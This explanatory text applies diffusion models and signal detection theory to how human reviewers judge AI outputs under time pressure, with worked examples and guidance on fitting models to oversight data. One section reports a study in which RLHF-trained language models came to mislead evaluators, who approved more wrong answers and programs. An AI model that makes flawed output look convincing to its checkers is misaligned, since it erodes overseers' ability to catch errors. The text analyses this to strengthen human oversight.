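In the second row, Elena's editor has asked her to hurry, so she settles for half as much evidence. In the third, the photographs are small and blurry, so she gathers evidence half as fast but still wants as much as before. Accuracy depends only on v multiplied by a, so halving either one has the same effect on it. Her decision times are four times as long in the third row as in the second, because she needs twice as much evidence and gathers it half as fast.

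The newspaper would observe judgment times that include 1.5 seconds of loading and clicking. They would average 7.8 seconds when she is unhurried, 3.5 seconds when she is less cautious and 9.6 seconds when the evidence is weaker. Faster loading and clicking could save at most 1.5 seconds, so they can't explain the whole drop from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. A drop of half a second would be harder to interpret, because a faster website could cause it without any change in her caution.

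### Why d′ falls when only caution falls

In both cases, d′ falls from 2.77 to 1.47, which looks like a large loss of sensitivity. When Elena starts halfway between the boundaries, her hit rate equals her rate of correct acceptances, and

d′ = 2 × z(P(correct))

Here z( ) is the function from signal detection theory, not the starting point. At these levels of accuracy, d′ is roughly 1.2 times va, so it depends equally on caution and drift rate.

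d′ measures how well Elena can tell flawed captions from sound ones at the moment she answers, while drift rate measures how quickly she takes in evidence. When she halves her caution, she takes in evidence at the same rate but stops sooner. A lower d′ under a time limit therefore does not show that someone extracts evidence less well.

The same applies to David, the pension fund reviewer whose time limit seemed to reduce only his sensitivity. The fund didn't record his decision times. The formulas imply that his average decision time would have fallen by about a third if the limit had reduced only his caution, and risen by about 5% if it had reduced only his drift rate.

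People can also mistake caution for poor ability when they look only at speed. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* (Parker and Ramsey, 2023) describes a case from research on ageing. Older adults are slower than younger ones at tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word, and some researchers took this as a sign of cognitive decline. When others analysed accuracy and response times together, they found that the older adults were more cautious, waiting for more evidence before answering.

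Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that telling people to hurry can lower their caution without changing their drift rate. Ratcliff and Rouder had three students judge whether squares of black and white pixels were bright or dark, with 8,160 trials each. In some blocks, the students saw a "too slow" message whenever they took longer than 550 milliseconds. In others, they were told to be as accurate as possible. They took about 400 milliseconds in the speed blocks and 500 to 900 in the accuracy blocks.

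Ratcliff and Rouder set the noise to 0.1, so we multiply their boundaries by ten to compare them with Elena's. After this scaling, the students' boundaries were between 0.73 and 0.80 when they hurried, and between 1.48 and 1.86 when they aimed for accuracy. Each student's drift rate for a given brightness was about the same under both instructions.

Ratcliff and McKoon found much the same with 14 students who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The boundary was 1.09 under speed instructions and 1.52 under accuracy instructions, and this change alone could explain the difference in both accuracy and response times. They also checked whether hurrying shortened non-decision time, but their estimates for the two conditions differed by only 6 milliseconds.

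These displays were simple enough to take in at a glance, so a student who hurried saw much the same thing as one who didn't. The court attorneys in Los Angeles have to skip parts of each file, and those parts may contain the best evidence. A time limit could therefore lower their drift rate as well as their caution, so an oversight study should estimate both.

### Two kinds of bias

So far, Elena has favoured neither answer. Suppose she now works with a caption system that is usually right, and she begins to lean towards accepting. The diffusion model can represent this in two ways.

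One is a shifted *starting point*. Her evidence stands at 4 instead of 3 before she looks at the picture, so she needs less evidence to accept and more to reject. A recommendation from another AI system might shift her starting point in the same way.

The other is a shifted *drift*. She still starts at 3, but she interprets every caption a little more favourably. If this adds 0.164 to the upward drift each time, her evidence moves towards "accept" at 0.564 for sound captions and towards "reject" at only 0.236 for flawed ones. Ratcliff and McKoon describe this as the exact counterpart of moving the cut-off in signal detection theory, because it changes what counts as evidence for one answer rather than the other.

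These two shifts produce exactly the same hit and false alarm rates. The table also shows how long her fastest and slowest correct answers take, excluding non-decision time.

| | No bias | Shifted starting point | Shifted drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed captions rejected | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| Sound captions rejected | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Fastest 10% of correct acceptances | under 1.9 s | under 1.0 s | under 1.7 s |
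| Slowest 10% of correct acceptances | over 12.3 s | over 9.6 s | over 9.5 s |
| Fastest 10% of correct rejections | under 1.9 s | under 2.9 s | under 2.2 s |
| Slowest 10% of correct rejections | over 12.3 s | over 14.1 s | over 15.7 s |

A shifted starting point and a shifted drift both give a d′ of 2.70 and a c of +0.49, so we can't use her accept and reject decisions to tell which bias she has. Average decision times don't help much either, because correct acceptances take 4.4 seconds with the shifted starting point and 5.0 with the shifted drift, and correct rejections take 7.7 seconds with both.

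The two shifts differ most clearly in her fastest answers. The shifted starting point matters most when a decision is quick, so it almost halves the time of her fastest acceptances and adds a second to her fastest rejections. The effect of the shifted drift builds up over time, so it is small for fast answers and large for slow ones. Ratcliff and McKoon use this pattern to tell the two apart, since a change in starting point moves both the fastest and the slowest responses, while a change in drift moves mainly the slowest.

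How far should Elena shift her starting point? Bogacz and colleagues give a formula for the best position when one answer is right more often than the other. If p is the share of sound captions and ln is the natural logarithm, then

z = a/2 + (1 / 2v) × ln(p / (1 − p))

With Elena's drift rate of 0.4, a starting point of 4 is right when 69% of captions are sound. If 95% are sound, the formula puts the starting point at 6.7, beyond the "accept" boundary, so she should accept every caption without looking. This follows from her level of caution. With equal numbers of flawed and sound captions, a boundary of 6 means that she answers once she is 91.7% sure. If 95% of captions are sound, she is already 95% sure that a caption is sound before she looks at it.

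The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true in oversight. Even so, it shows how an overseer could approve everything without being lazy or careless. She might be using a standard of certainty that works well when flaws are common, even though they are rare in her job.

Bogacz and colleagues report that when some items are harder than others, people should shift their drift as well as their starting point. This is probably because a caption that still leaves Elena undecided after a long time is likely to be a hard one, so she should rely less on what she sees and more on how often captions are sound. A shift in drift does this because its effect grows the longer she takes.

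It's less clear whether people do this. In an earlier experiment by Ratcliff and colleagues that mixed easy and hard items, both the starting point and the drift changed substantially when one answer became more common. Ratcliff and McKoon mixed four levels of difficulty and told 17 students that 75% of the dot clouds in a block would move in one direction. The students' fastest responses in that direction became up to 100 milliseconds faster, which suggests that the starting point shifted, but the drift changed only slightly.

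### Fast errors and slow errors

In the basic model, wrong and right answers take equally long on average when the decision process starts halfway between the boundaries, but this is almost never true of real people. Ratcliff and McKoon note that errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard or people aim for accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or people hurry.

Ratcliff's solution was to let the model's quantities vary from one judgment to the next. Variation in drift rate makes errors slower than correct answers. Ratcliff and Rouder illustrate this with two equally common kinds of item. People get 95% of the easy items right and take 400 milliseconds on each, and they get 80% of the hard ones right and take 600. Within each kind, errors take as long as correct answers. But four out of five errors occur on hard items, so errors average 560 milliseconds, while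 correct answers average 491.

Variation in starting point makes errors faster. Suppose Elena starts at 4 for half of the sound captions, perhaps after a run of good ones, and at 2 for the other half, perhaps after catching a mistake. Most of her wrong rejections happen when she starts at 2, because she is then close to rejecting and gets there quickly. Her wrong rejections take 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 for her correct acceptances.

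With both kinds of variation, the same person's errors can be faster than their correct answers on some items and slower on others. One student in Ratcliff and Rouder's experiment, K.R., took about 450 milliseconds to judge the easiest squares correctly and 350 to 400 to judge them incorrectly. On harder squares, K.R.'s correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and the errors took 900 to 1,000.

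The full model also lets non-decision time vary, which mainly affects the spread of the fastest responses. This variation could be large in oversight work, since one picture may load instantly and the next take two seconds.

Before attributing fast or slow errors to variation between judgments, we should compare wrong acceptances with correct acceptances, and wrong rejections with correct rejections. If Elena always starts at 4, her wrong acceptances take 4.4 seconds on average and her wrong rejections 7.7, even if nothing varies between judgments. This difference comes entirely from her bias, and her correct acceptances also take 4.4 seconds. Large samples help too, because people make few errors, and Ratcliff and McKoon warn that estimates of variation in drift and starting point are less accurate than those of the main quantities.

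Lower caution also makes fast errors more likely. When the boundaries are close together, even a small variation in the starting point can put someone most of the way to a wrong answer. If the newspaper wants a second person to recheck some of Elena's acceptances, which ones to choose depends on her time pressure. Her slowest acceptances are the most likely to be wrong when she works without hurry on captions of mixed difficulty, but under a tight time limit her fastest ones may be.

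## Choosing how to limit judgment time

Suppose Elena's newspaper plans to double the number of captions she checks and wants to know beforehand how many errors she would miss. It could test her by giving her ten seconds per caption, paying her for speed, or asking her to hurry. All three would make her answer sooner, but each leaves her different decisions to make, so her response times don't mean the same thing in each case.

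### Six kinds of time pressure

| Kind of pressure | What Elena still controls | What her response time means | Which model applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline per caption | When to answer, up to the limit | How long she gathered evidence, cut off at the limit | Diffusion model, perhaps with shrinking boundaries |
| Limited viewing time | When to answer, but not how long she can look | Looking, plus any thinking after the picture has gone | Fixed-time formula, as an approximation |
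| Signal to answer now | Only which answer to give | How fast she reacts to the signal | Fixed-time formula or levelling-off curve |
| Total budget for a batch | How to divide her time among the captions | How long she chose to spend on this caption rather than on others | Diffusion model, though her caution may change as the budget runs down |
| Speed instructions | When to answer and how much evidence to gather | How long she gathered evidence | Diffusion model |
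| Pay for speed | When to answer and how much evidence to gather | How long she gathered evidence, given what time costs her | Diffusion model |

Speed instructions are the easiest method to use and, according to *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), the most common. But people decide for themselves what "fast" means. One reviewer may halve her time while another barely changes, and both tend to drift back towards their natural pace. Heitz doubts that people can keep more than about three levels of urgency distinct.

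Time pressure can also change more than people's caution. Ratcliff and McKoon's students kept the same drift rate when they hurried, but *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* lists several experiments in which speed pressure changed drift rates too, and a few in which it changed non-decision time.

Paying people for both speed and accuracy makes the trade-off between them explicit. In one scheme that Heitz describes, people earn a fixed amount for each correct answer and lose a fixed amount for each second they take. If Elena earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 1 cent per second, an answer after four seconds would gain her 6 cents if it was correct and lose her 4 cents if it was wrong. People need practice before they respond to such a scheme, so it doesn't suit a test that switches often between fast and slow conditions.

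A time budget for a whole batch of judgments is probably closest to ordinary office work. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, gave online participants a total of 600 steps to make as many decisions as they could. On each trial, a pigeon wandered across the screen towards one of two piles of seeds, and the participant had to say which pile it was heading for. Waiting another step gave them better evidence but left fewer steps for later decisions.

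People waited for more evidence when a wrong answer cost four coins than when it cost nothing. They varied a good deal in how cautious they were, and those who were cautious in one block tended to be cautious in the next (correlation 0.68). They were less good at dividing the budget between trials with strong and weak evidence. When the two kinds came in random order, they would have earned more by requiring more evidence before answering on the strong trials, but they used about the same boundary for both.

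### Answering at a fixed moment

In the other two methods, Elena doesn't control the timing. With a limited viewing time, the picture disappears after, say, four seconds, though she can go on thinking about what she saw. With a signal, her buttons stay locked until a tone sounds, and then she has to answer at once. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* explains that laboratory studies usually allow no more than 300 milliseconds after the tone, but someone using a mouse would need longer. If the tone's timing is unpredictable, she can't plan to settle for less evidence on the captions that will be cut short.

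A set answer time also makes the mathematics simpler than when Elena ends the judgment herself. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, point out that a person who must answer at a set time compares the evidence with one threshold, while a person who chooses when to answer needs two. The one-threshold case is the one in signal detection theory, with its two bell curves and single cut-off.

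Let Elena start halfway between the boundaries, and call that point zero. After T seconds of looking, her evidence for sound captions averages vT, and for flawed captions it averages −vT. The noise has a variance of 1 per second, so after T seconds its standard deviation is √T. The centres of the two curves are 2vT apart, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

d′ = 2vT / √T = 2v√T

Caution doesn't appear in this formula. If two groups of reviewers both weigh the evidence until the signal and answer at the same moment, neither can have stopped sooner, so the group with the lower d′ took in evidence more slowly. A shifted starting point changes only c, not d′, because it moves both curves by the same amount.

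With Elena's drift rate of 0.4, d′ is 1.6 after four seconds and 3.2 after sixteen, so doubling her sensitivity takes four times as long. Fixed times are also inefficient. When Elena decides for herself when to stop, she reaches a d′ of 2.77 in 6.3 seconds on average, because she can answer clear captions quickly and spend longer on the others. If she had to answer every caption after the same time, she would need 12 seconds to reach the same d′.

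### Why the curve levels off

The square-root formula has no ceiling, so it implies that Elena would become almost perfect if she looked for long enough. In experiments with a signal, the speed-accuracy curve flattens instead, and researchers usually describe it with a different formula:

d′(t) = L × (1 − exp(−(t − t₀) / k)) for t > t₀, and 0 before that

L is the ceiling. The intercept t₀ is the time when people start to do better than guessing, and k sets how quickly they approach the ceiling. People cover 63% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling in the first k seconds after t₀, and 95% in the first 3k seconds. In an experiment, t is the delay before the signal plus the average time people take to react to it.

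The two formulas can be hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. This table compares the square-root formula for Elena with a levelling-off curve that has L = 3, t₀ = 0.5 seconds and k = 5 seconds.

| Seconds of looking | d′, square-root formula | d′, levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| 16 | 3.20 | 2.86 |
| 36 | 4.80 | 3.00 |

A newspaper that tested only four and nine seconds couldn't tell which curve was right. The difference matters if the newspaper is considering giving Elena half a minute per caption, because she would gain a lot on one curve and almost nothing on the other.

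Sensitivity can level off for several reasons. One is that captions differ in how much evidence they offer. If drift rates vary between captions with a standard deviation of s, the formula becomes

d′ = 2v√T / √(1 + s²T)

which can never exceed 2v/s. With s = 0.25, Elena's ceiling is 3.2, and after sixteen seconds she reaches 2.26 instead of 3.2. More time helps her to average out her own noise, but it doesn't help with a misleading picture. Elena may also simply have seen everything there is to see.

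Heitz also raises the possibility that when the signal comes late, people have already made up their minds and are waiting for permission to answer. The ceiling would then reflect their caution. One remedy is to let people answer whenever they like and interrupt them with a signal on only some items. This shows both how long they choose to take and how much they know when interrupted.

Deadlines and signals can give similar curves. Heitz describes one experiment that used both methods with the same people and task. The results agreed closely, although people did somewhat worse with the signal, perhaps because they also had to watch for it.

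### Boundaries that shrink as a deadline nears

With a deadline, Elena can still stop when she has enough evidence, but she may run out of time first. If she had ten seconds per caption and kept her usual boundary of 6, she would still be undecided on about 17% of captions when time ran out. If a late answer counts as a failure, it makes sense for her to demand less evidence as the deadline approaches. The diffusion model represents this with *collapsing boundaries*, which are upper and lower boundaries that move toward each other over time.

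Her slow answers would then be less accurate than her fast ones. The basic model's accuracy formula still applies if a is the gap when she answers. Her accuracy falls from the usual 91.7% to 83% when the gap has shrunk to 4, and to 69% when it has shrunk to 2.

In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) studied four people who judged which way clouds of dots were moving and tried to earn as many points per minute as they could. After each person completed more than 2,000 trials, the researchers began secretly adding deadlines to a random half of the trials. If the person took too long, the trial ended as though they had blinked or looked away. The deadlines would have cancelled about 10% of trials if nobody had changed their behaviour.

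People sped up without being told anything. Their response times fell by 34% on displays with no overall motion and by 9% on the clearest ones, and the deadlines cancelled fewer than 5% of trials. This comparison uses only trials without a deadline, because a deadline cuts off the slowest answers and so lowers the average even if nobody hurries.

Even before the deadlines were introduced, slow answers were less accurate than fast ones to equally clear displays, and the difference grew afterwards. Kira and colleagues conclude that the boundaries shrank during each decision and shrank faster under time pressure. The growth in the difference when only time pressure had changed is stronger evidence for this than the slow errors alone, which variation in drift rate can also produce.

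Other evidence supports fixed boundaries. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) reports that, over nearly 50 years, models with fixed boundaries had fitted data on consumer choices, eyewitness testimony and memory without any systematic misfit. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* reports that newer experiments and large reanalyses of published data found little or no support for shrinking boundaries in people.

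Researchers in most of these studies had to infer the boundaries from answers and response times. In the pigeon task, the evidence is the pigeon's position, so Kalburge and colleagues could see how much evidence people had when they decided. The boundaries declined only slightly over time, even when strong and weak evidence were mixed. In theory, boundaries should shrink in that case, because a person who is still undecided is probably facing a hard decision. But the deadline in that experiment applied only to the batch of decisions as a whole.

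Shrinking boundaries seem more plausible where there is a real cut-off. In *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation boosts evidence accumulation during perceptual decision making*, participants had 2.5 seconds to answer, and a model with shrinking boundaries fitted their data better than one with fixed boundaries. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) modelled how 16 people in a driving simulator decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car, using boundaries that shrank as the car came closer. The model reproduced both the decisions and the response times, but the researchers built the shrinkage in from the start, so the good fit doesn't show that fixed boundaries would have done worse.

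Trying both the fixed-boundary and shrinking-boundary versions makes sense for an oversight study with a deadline per item. If Elena's boundaries shrink but the analyst assumes they are fixed, the single value for caution will average how careful she was early and late in each item.

### When everyone uses the whole limit

A deadline can also be so tight that it hides caution altogether. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a language model's outputs were correct, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF adjusts a model so that its outputs get higher ratings from people or from a program that imitates their ratings.

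In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with ratings specific to the task and another with general ratings from a public chatbot comparison site. Preference training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved many more of the incorrect ones.

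| | Wrong outputs approved | Share of all judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approving a wrong output is a miss, so the hit rate on programs fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. To calculate d′ and c we also need the false alarm rate, which Wen and colleagues don't state. We can estimate it from their other figures if we make two assumptions: that the share of wrong outputs, w, stayed the same, and that the approval rates in the table hold for all wrong outputs. (The researchers calculated them only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

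If m is the share of wrong outputs approved and f the share of correct outputs rejected, then

all approvals = wm + (1 − w)(1 − f)

all mistakes = wm + (1 − w)f

Adding the two gives 2wm + 1 − w, so the sum rises by 2w times any rise in m. On programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points, mistakes by 14.4 and m by 18.3. So w = (14.3 + 14.4) / (2 × 18.3), or 0.78, and the second equation then gives f. The same steps work for the questions, where approvals rose by 6.0 points with task-specific ratings and 9.4 with general ones.

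| | Estimated false alarm rate | Estimated d′ | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 44% → 53% | 0.4 → −0.5 | 0.0 → +0.2 |
| Questions, general ratings | 38% → 36% | 0.4 → −0.2 | +0.1 → +0.4 |
| Programs | 38% → 38% | 0.9 → 0.4 | −0.1 → +0.1 |

These estimates are rough. Each approval rate for wrong outputs comes from about a hundred outputs, so the standard error of each d′ is at least 0.2. The true d′ for general ratings, estimated as slightly negative, could easily be zero. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a rejection, and a different choice would change c. Still, the result for programs resembles Ben's, with fewer hits, the same false alarm rate and a higher c, so it looks like a loss of sensitivity.

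For questions, we can't tell from the recorded times whether people examined the trained model's outputs less carefully. People used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign of equal effort. This does show that people didn't give up early. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, probably well over 3,000 words, which is too much for anyone to read carefully in three minutes. Someone who wanted four minutes and someone who wanted fifteen would both have stopped at three, so people's caution could have risen or fallen a great deal without changing the recorded times.

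The results for the programs are a little more informative. Average times rose from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600, and evaluators ran slightly more tests. This is some evidence against a drop in caution, though many evaluators were probably close to the time limit there too.

A limit that everyone reaches has the advantage of resembling a signal to answer. If the evaluators were still weighing evidence when their three minutes ran out, the formula d′ = 2v√T applies, and a lower d′ at the same T means the evidence was weaker or more misleading. The experiment can't show how much better the evaluators would have done with more time, because each task had only one limit.

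### Time that people choose for themselves

Ordinary records can mislead when they are used to estimate the value of more time by checking whether reviewers are more accurate on the items they spend longer on. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) provides an example of such data. In that study, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces with access to an AI chatbot, and Tabach warned some of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Then 251 judges read the pieces in pairs, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". Both writers had access to the chatbot, so the choice had no right answer in the usual sense. Tabach instead measured how often judges picked the warned writer, which was 54% of the time.

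Judges had to wait ten seconds before responding, then could take as long as they liked. They picked the warned writer about 48% of the time in the fastest quarter of responses, which took less than 10.6 seconds, and 55% to 57% of the time in the three slower quarters.

Even so, a few more seconds might not help the fast judges. Someone who answers within 0.6 seconds of being allowed to may have been waiting to click, and would not necessarily read more if the wait were longer. Each judge gave about eight responses, so a modest number of impatient people could account for much of the fastest quarter. Among the slower three quarters, there was no clear gain from taking longer.

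In other data, slower judgments are less accurate because more of them are on hard cases. Suppose half of Elena's captions are easy, with a drift rate of 0.6, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.2. If her boundary stays at 6, she gets 97% of the easy ones right in 4.7 seconds on average, and 77% of the hard ones right in 8.1 seconds. Someone reading her records might conclude that taking longer makes her less accurate. But if she required twice as much evidence on the hard captions, she would get 92% of them right, taking about 25 seconds each on average.

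Comparing captions of equal difficulty doesn't solve the problem. In the simplest diffusion model, as *Fast and slow errors* explains, accuracy within one condition doesn't depend on response time, even though hurrying people makes them less accurate. Every answer comes at the same boundary, however long the evidence takes to reach it. If the boundaries shrink, as Kira and colleagues found, slow answers are less accurate.

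Comparisons between people can also mislead. A reviewer who takes longer and is more accurate may be more cautious, in which case her colleagues could improve by copying her. But she may also be more experienced or more interested in the work, and then part of her advantage doesn't come from the extra time. The newspaper can only find out what more time would do by assigning time limits at random and comparing accuracy between them.

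### Picking limits from an untimed pilot

The limits should come from a pilot in which reviewers work without time pressure, on the same kind of material and with the same screen. They need enough practice first for their times to settle, or the pilot will make them look slower than they are. With her usual drift rate and boundary, and 1.5 seconds for loading and clicking, Elena's judgment times would look like this:

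| Share of captions finished | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment time | 3.4 s | 4.5 s | 6.4 s | 9.6 s | 13.8 s |

Heitz recommends deadlines that cover slightly more than the range of untimed responses. Deadlines that are too short make people start guessing, and ones that are too long have no effect. For Elena, limits of 3, 4.5, 6.5, 10 and 15 seconds would work. A two-second limit would leave her only half a second to look at the picture.

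Fitting the levelling-off curve requires at least three time limits, because the curve has three unknowns. But such a curve can usually pass close to any three sensible points, so a fourth or fifth limit is needed to check its shape. At least one limit should be long enough for sensitivity to have stopped rising. Otherwise the estimate of the ceiling is mostly guesswork, as the comparison of the two formulas showed. Heitz also advises presenting the limits in random order, and each more than once, so that practice doesn't make the later ones look better.

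Researchers who need only mild pressure can set one limit near the 90th percentile of the pilot times. Kira and colleagues similarly chose deadlines that would cancel about a tenth of trials, but they adjusted the deadlines to each person, which puts fast and slow people under similar pressure. An organisation that plans to impose one limit on everybody should test that limit on everybody, partly to learn how its slower reviewers will cope.

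When items vary greatly in length, no single time limit suits them all, so it is better to run the pilot separately for each type of item. The limits tested should also include the time people get in practice. For the Los Angeles court, that would mean testing the four minutes its attorneys average, the 14 minutes that trained law students needed, and a few values on either side.

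## Fitting a diffusion model to oversight data and checking it

After Elena's newspaper tests its caption checkers at several time limits, it has a list of answers and judgment times. An analyst turns the list into estimates in six steps: code the responses, set rules for outliers and timeouts, choose which quantities may differ between conditions, fit the model, simulate new data from the fit, and compare the simulated data with the real data. Myers and colleagues advise making decisions about the model before collecting any data. An analyst who has seen the results may unintentionally choose the outlier rule that gives the more interesting answer.

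### Preparing the records

Each row of the data should record who judged the output, the time limit, whether the output was flawed, the reviewer's answer and the response time. The analyst then decides what the model's two boundaries stand for. If they stand for "accept" and "reject", the analyst can estimate whether a reviewer starts out nearer to accepting. Using "correct" and "wrong" instead makes the arithmetic simpler, but the fit can't show a lean towards accepting, because accepting is correct for some outputs and wrong for others. An "unsure" button is a problem with either choice, since the standard model allows only two answers.

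The model also assumes that every answer comes from weighing evidence. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) calls any other answer, such as a random guess, a contaminant and warns that contaminants can bias the estimates. If a reviewer rejects flawed and sound captions equally often when answering within two seconds, those answers contain no information about the captions, and the analyst can exclude them. Very slow answers are harder to judge, because a reviewer who takes a minute may be thinking hard or talking on the phone. A log of when the reviewer switched to another window helps distinguish careful thought from distraction.

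Deleting the items on which time ran out can badly distort the results. Suppose Elena gets ten seconds to look at each caption, works exactly as she does without a limit, and runs out of time on about 17% of captions. If the analyst deletes those and fits the rest with the simple method described below, her drift rate comes out at 0.57 instead of 0.4, her boundary at 4.2 instead of 6, and her non-decision time at 3.0 seconds instead of 1.5. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that the limit made her less cautious and quicker to take in evidence.

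The remedy is to keep those items and record only that the answer would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such data *censored*. In a dissertation at the University of Mannheim, Henrich developed a way to fit censored data in Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics.

Next, the analyst chooses which parameters may differ between conditions. Drift rate should be free to differ between easy and hard items. If the conditions are different time limits, it's safest to let caution, drift rate and non-decision time all differ, because if only caution can change, every difference between conditions will appear as a difference in caution. The starting point should also be free to change if reviewers expect more flaws in one condition than in another.

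Each free parameter needs data, and errors are usually the scarcest kind. Boag and colleagues recommend using material on which people make errors 5% to 35% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten errors per condition, so a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time would have to judge 200 items in each. Most outputs in live oversight are sound, so collecting enough reviewer errors requires seeding many faulty ones.

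### The EZ method

The quickest way to fit the model is the *EZ method*, which psychologists introduced in 2007. For each reviewer and condition, it needs only the share of correct answers, P, and the mean, M, and variance, V, of the time those correct answers took. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2024), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, set the noise to 1, as in Elena's examples. The three formulas are then

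v = [L × (P²L − PL + P − 0.5) / V]^(1/4), where L = ln(P / (1 − P))

a = L / v

non-decision time = M − (a / 2v) × (1 − exp(−va)) / (1 + exp(−va))

They apply when P is between 0.5 and 1. A perfect score makes L infinite, and the usual fix is to count half an error, as with d′.

Farid and Grace check captions at another newspaper. In a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound captions, both are right 76.9% of the time, but Grace takes more than twice as long.

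| | Correct | Mean time | Variance | Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 76.9% | 5.0 s | 2.58 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.0 s |
| Grace | 76.9% | 11.1 s | 41.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 3.0 s |

For Farid, L is ln(0.769 / 0.231), or 1.20. The part in round brackets comes to 0.055. Multiplying it by L gives 0.066, dividing by 2.58 gives 0.0256, and the fourth root of that is his drift rate, 0.4. His boundary is 1.20 / 0.4 = 3. The last formula puts his average decision time at 2.0 seconds, which leaves 3.0 seconds of non-decision time. The same steps give Grace half his drift rate and twice his boundary.

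Grace and Farid have the same d′, 1.47, but Grace gathers evidence more slowly. If the newspaper told her to work at Farid's pace, she would probably do much worse than he does. Training or larger pictures might help her more.

It is easy to make a mistake when converting units. According to the notes to the online calculator *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, converting times from milliseconds to seconds requires dividing the mean by 1,000 but the variance by 1,000,000. If Farid divided his variance by only 1,000, he would get a non-decision time of about minus 59 seconds. A negative non-decision time always means that either the arithmetic or the model's assumptions are wrong.

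With 100 captions, the standard errors of Farid's estimates are about 0.08 for drift rate, 0.25 for caution and 0.2 seconds for non-decision time. As a fraction of the estimate, the standard error for caution is less than half that for drift rate.

These figures depend on clean data. Suppose Farid takes a phone call during one caption, so one of his 77 correct answers takes 60 seconds. The variance rises from 2.58 to about 42. The EZ method now gives him Grace's drift rate and caution, and a non-decision time of minus 2.4 seconds. A single interruption can reverse the comparison between two reviewers because the method depends heavily on the variance.

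The EZ method also assumes that people start halfway between the boundaries and that the model's parameters stay the same from one judgment to the next. The first assumption is doubtful for overseers, who often expect outputs to be sound. The analyst can check it by comparing the speed of right and wrong answers to the same kind of caption. If Farid starts nearer to "accept", his correct answers will be faster than his mistakes on sound captions and slower on flawed ones. One version of *ezdm*, a model for the statistics language R, also estimates the starting point.

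### Pooling information across reviewers

Many reviewers will be too busy to judge more than a few dozen test items. With 40 captions instead of 100, the standard error of Farid's drift rate rises to 0.12, nearly a third of the drift rate itself. Hierarchical fitting reduces this problem by estimating all the reviewers' drift rates together. It assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, estimates the centre and spread of that distribution, and uses them to refine each reviewer's estimate.

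For example, suppose drift rates among the newspaper's reviewers average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One reviewer's judgments of 40 captions, fitted alone, give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.12. Much of her difference from the average could be chance, so the hierarchical estimate moves more than halfway back towards the group, to about 0.48, and its uncertainty falls from 0.12 to about 0.08. If she had judged 400 captions, her own data would count for far more and the estimate would stay near 0.6.

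Most hierarchical fits are also Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for each quantity rather than a single best guess. *HDDM*, the paper behind a popular Python program of the same name, presents this approach as an improvement on older fitting methods that needed many response times and gave only point estimates. The comparison between time limits then takes into account the uncertainty about each reviewer. If the analyst instead calculates one EZ estimate per person and compares the averages, a reviewer with 20 answers counts as much as one with 200.

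The two approaches can be combined. Chávez De la Peña, Shin and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *EZCognitivePsychometrics*, use the EZ formulas in reverse to predict accuracy and the mean and variance of response times from drift rate, caution and non-decision time. They treat the number of correct answers as a binomial count, like heads in a series of coin tosses, so a short test counts for less than a long one. This is much faster than fitting every response time, but it keeps the EZ method's sensitivity to outliers.

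Captions differ, as reviewers do. *Hierarchical Diffusion Models for Two-Choice Response Times*, by Vandekerckhove, Tuerlinckx and Lee, extends the method to allow for unexplained differences between items. These differences matter when a study gives every reviewer the same 20 seeded errors. Another 20 might be easier or harder to spot, so ignoring the differences would make the results look more certain than they are.

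Hierarchical estimates are good for comparing conditions but risky for appraising staff. A reviewer who is poor at spotting flaws will look closer to average than she is, especially if she has judged few items.

### Comparing the fit with the data

To simulate one of Farid's judgments, a computer starts a running total at 1.5, halfway to his boundary of 3, and updates it in steps of a hundredth of a second. At each step it adds 0.004, which is his drift rate times the length of the step, and a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the total reaches 0 or 3, the computer records the answer and adds 3.0 seconds to the time. After a few thousand repetitions, the analyst can compare the simulated answers with Farid's real ones.

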